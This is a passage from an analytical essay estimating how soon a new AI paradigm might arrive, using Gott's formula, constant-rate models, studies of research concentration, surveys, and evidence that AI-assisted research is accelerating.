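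### How the starting date changes the estimate

The formula's only input is the time that has already passed, so the answer depends heavily on which event starts the clock.

| Last advance of this size | Years by 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Even chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models, 2024 (training stage) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years |
| Transformer, 2017 (architecture) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years |
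| Deep learning, 2010 (Alexander's date) | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years |
| Perceptron, 1957 (principle of learning) | 69 | 23 years | 69 years |

Alexander's estimates of three to five years therefore apply to a new architecture or something like the rise of deep learning. The same formula gives a far longer wait for someone like David Deutsch, who thinks a principle of learning is missing. It gives a 50% chance that the wait will end within 69 years, but that falls to 14 years if we count from 2012, since learning from data became the dominant approach to computer vision only after that.

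The estimate for the current trend is just as sensitive to the start date. Dating the trend from 2012, when deep learning began its run of successes, lowers the chance that it ends within two years from 22 to about 13 per cent. But Alexander also says the trend should be dated from when it last changed shape. Epoch AI's index sped up in about April 2024. Dated from then, the present trend would be only two years old in May 2026 and would have an even chance of changing again within two years, possibly by speeding up further.

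### If breakthroughs arrive at a constant rate

In a constant-rate model, a breakthrough is equally likely in every year, however long ago the last one came. If the average wait is w years, the chance of a breakthrough within t years is

1 − exp(−t/w)

The average depends on which past breakthroughs are counted, and experts count different ones. In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) count three since 2012: AlexNet (the network that won that year's ImageNet contest), the transformer and large language models. That is two arrivals in the 14 years after AlexNet, or one every seven years. Alexander's longer list has the neural networks of the 1950s, the multi-layer perceptron (1967), deep learning and the transformer. That is three arrivals in the 69 years after 1957, or one every 23 years.

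| Method | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Gott's formula, from the transformer | 25% | 36% |
| Constant rate, one every 7 years | 35% | 51% |
| Constant rate, one every 23 years | 12% | 20% |

Alexander's 25 per cent lies between the two constant-rate estimates, so it is a reasonable guess with a wide margin of error. The higher estimate also depends on counting large language models as a breakthrough comparable to the transformer, although they are mostly larger transformers with additional stages of training.

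The two models would diverge if no transformer-sized advance came for a long time. After nine more years without one, Gott's formula would put the median wait at 18 years, while the constant-rate estimates would hardly change.

Alexander considers whether the next advance might be harder to find than the last, but argues that fields usually gain researchers as they mature, which keeps the time between advances roughly constant. In his own list, however, the gaps are about 10, 43 and 7 years. He expects the recent growth in the number of AI researchers to make the wait shorter than Lindy's Law suggests.

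### From the wait to the delay

A successor that arrives before current methods stop improving causes no delay at all. Applying Gott's formula to both events gives a rough idea of how often this would happen. If the current trend is seven years old, the transformer is nine, and the two events are independent, the chance of a delay longer than d years is

∫₀^∞ [7/(7 + x)²] · [9/(9 + x + d)] dx

The first bracket is the probability density for the trend ending x years from now. The second is the chance that the successor takes at least d years longer than that. The result is a 46 per cent chance of no delay, a 15 per cent chance of a delay of up to five years, and a 39 per cent chance of a longer one, including a 31 per cent chance of a delay of more than ten years.

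By Alexander's own rule, then, a new paradigm needn't cause a long delay, but a long delay is still quite likely. His more optimistic conclusion depends on a link between scaling failing and a new paradigm arriving. He argues that AI companies have little reason to risk money on a new method while scaling still works. If it stopped working, they would turn to the proposals they already have, and he expects "a few months of confusion" before one succeeded.

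A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspects that models don't keep learning after release mainly because it would be impractical and expensive. Companies replace their models every few months, so a customer whose copy had learned on the job would have to start again with each new version. If new versions stopped bringing large gains, continual learning would become more attractive. This assumes that the technical problems are nearly solved, which researchers such as Steven Byrnes doubt.

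Having a candidate for the next paradigm has not always been enough to end a plateau in AI. Researchers knew about neural networks before progress in speech recognition stalled, but the plateau lasted about seven years because they lacked the computing power to train deep ones.

### Would a successor start where the old method stopped?

Alexander thinks computing power would no longer be an obstacle. In his account, companies spent most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT scaling up. A company that adopted a new method in 2030 could train it at full size almost immediately. He therefore expects the new method to start where language models stop and to improve at the same rate. If so, extending the current trend would give the right forecast even if the method changed.

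Reasoning models fit this prediction well. They arrived without a pause, and Epoch AI found that they started above other models and improved two to three times as fast. But developers make a reasoning model by training an existing language model further, so it starts with that model's abilities. A new architecture would probably have to be trained from scratch, though it could use the same data centres and much of the same data. The argument is weakest for a new principle of learning. Today's AI chips are good at multiplying large tables of numbers, and a method that searched for programs or imitated the brain might gain much less from them.

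Other technologies give mixed support. New types of disk drive often started out worse on the usual measure than the ones they replaced. When processor clock speeds levelled off, extra cores replaced only part of the lost growth. American oil production took 38 years to fall from its peak to its low before a new technique revived it.

There is also no strong reason to expect a new paradigm to improve at the same rate as the current one. AI has improved quickly while the world's computing capacity for it was growing about 3.3 times a year. If that growth had stopped by the time a new method arrived, the method would start with a very large stock of chips that was no longer growing, and it might improve more slowly. It could also improve much faster at first, by immediately using all of those chips more effectively.

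Alexander's argument assumes that companies could still afford to run all those chips. A plateau might frighten investors, and companies would then have to search for a new method with less money.

### Does each breakthrough make the next one harder to find?

Some readers of Alexander's essay took comfort in the idea that nobody can predict when researchers will overcome an obstacle such as continual learning. Lu and colleagues agree that breakthroughs are unpredictable, and write that neither publication statistics nor reviewers' verdicts reliably show which line of research will start the next one. Unpredictability alone is no reason to expect a long wait, since the next breakthrough could also come next year. But Lu and colleagues give another reason for pessimism: a breakthrough can draw so many researchers to one approach that too few work on the ideas that might replace it.

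This challenges Alexander's reliance on the growing number of researchers. If a field grows from 1,000 people to 10,000 while the share working on the leading method rises from 50 to 95 per cent, the number working on alternatives stays at 500.

Lu and colleagues analysed 7.18 million computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They extracted the ten most distinctive words from each abstract, meaning words common in that abstract but rare in others. They then calculated a Gini coefficient for each year's words, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every word is equally common and approaches 1 when a few words dominate. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, when the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Citation inequality also rose, from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69.

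The researchers also followed authors who moved between AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 moves, 54 per cent ended in AI. A balanced exchange would also have close to half of all moves ending there, because every move between AI and another field either enters AI or leaves it. The finding that more authors entered AI than left it in every year is better evidence of concentration.

Lu and colleagues measured the supply of ideas by counting nouns. They treated a noun as an established idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in each of two consecutive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. The number of living ideas rose along an S-curve after AlexNet and again after the transformer. Both times it then fell below the curve's ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The researchers found a similar cycle in structural biology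 after cryo-electron microscopy and after AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program.

The evidence for narrowing attention is fairly strong, because the result held when the researchers used five or fifteen words per paper instead of ten. The evidence for exhaustion is much weaker. The researchers fitted a curve with six adjustable numbers separately to each period, including 2012 to 2017, which has only about six yearly values, so the curve could fit almost any data. The most recent values are also incomplete, because a noun first used widely in 2025 could not yet have appeared in a second year's papers. The researchers call the period since 2022 too short for a definite conclusion.

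Counting nouns can also miss important ideas that are named with ordinary words, such as "attention" and "transformer", which became names for parts of a neural network. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with phrases and got similar results, which partly answers this objection.

Most importantly, Lu and colleagues did not measure whether narrower attention delays the next breakthrough. By their dates, five years passed between AlexNet and the transformer, and another five between the transformer and large language models, even though researchers' attention was narrowing throughout the second period. Some of the search for alternatives may also be missing from published papers, because companies with more than a billion dollars each are now pursuing some of the candidates and don't have to publish what they find. Lu and colleagues think the seeds of the next breakthrough almost certainly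 already exist in the field. Their results are a good reason to fund unfashionable research, but they don't show how many years to add to a forecast.

### What the AAAI survey asked

The best-known survey on whether current methods are enough appears in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. Of the 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence.

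The survey question did not cover how large a change AI would need or how long it would take. A researcher who expected one more training stage within a year could give the same answer as one who expected a new principle of learning in fifty years. The question also left unclear whether reasoning models, then only months old, counted as scaling or as something new. Most respondents doubted that scaling alone would be enough, but this result is compatible with a short delay.

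People who chose to answer may also differ from the rest of the field, and academics have less access to the largest models than company researchers do. The survey predates GPT-6, the ARC-AGI-3 results and the mathematical proofs of 2026, so it is a poor guide to what AI researchers think now.

### Does AI-assisted research shorten the wait?

AI systems now do a substantial part of AI research, and past intervals between breakthroughs don't account for this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. OpenAI concluded that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

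OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up on the "jagged frontier", estimates that agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

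Finding a new paradigm depends heavily on choosing what to try, and OpenAI's agents do little of that. In the September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of their output, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. If these decisions take a fifth of a project's time and agents make everything else ten times faster, the whole project goes about 3.6 times faster. Even infinitely fast agents could not make it more than five times faster unless they also took over the decisions.

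METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in pace is more direct evidence. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with 80 per cent of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

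Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress would require a much larger boost to researchers. Capabilities grow through both computing power and better methods. If AI speeds up only the methods, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and in a simple model where the two matter equally,

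progress in methods ∝ √(researchers' work × computing power for experiments)

With computing power unchanged, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much research work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Cotra estimates the present boost at about ten times, because the easier improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times. Both figures are very uncertain.

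If the whole field searched for new paradigms 2.5 times as fast (the middle of Cotra's range for methods), the next three years would contain 7.5 years of research at the old pace. The chance of a transformer-sized advance within three years would then rise from 25 to 45 per cent under Gott's formula. The constant-rate estimates would rise from 35 to 66 per cent and from 12 to 28 per cent.

Those figures are probably too high, because METR's evidence comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, and most improvements to AI methods are much smaller than the transformer. A new architecture is the kind of paradigm that agents could most easily help find, because they can train a small version and check automatically whether it predicts text better for the same amount of computation. However, a small test may miss an advantage that appears only at scale. A new principle of learning might do badly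 on familiar measures at first, leaving agents with no reliable score to improve.

### The sceptical case about self-improvement

The futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI research will accelerate without limit. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In a simple version of this loop, a 10-point improvement would lead to another 1 or 2 points, and then to a fraction of a point. The total would be 11 to 12.5 points, and the process would then stop unless people and new computing power kept it going.

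An extrapolation from METR's tests suggested that by September the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's internal data to estimate a task length of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. Some of the difference may arise because researchers sometimes give agents impossible tasks, an objection that Naam discusses. But if agents often fail at short tasks, people have to keep checking their work.

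Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, though he admits that the estimate could be wrong. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is speeding up its own development but does not expect a sudden takeoff. Both positions are compatible with a shorter wait for a new paradigm, because a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still make research two or three times faster.

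The length of each round of improvement also matters. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that growth can't become infinitely fast in a finite time unless the length of a round falls rapidly towards zero. If the first round took six months and each later one took half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds would fit into a year, but only four would fit if no round could take less than a month. Testing a new paradigm at full scale requires a large training run, so even very fast automated researchers would have to wait for the results before building on them.
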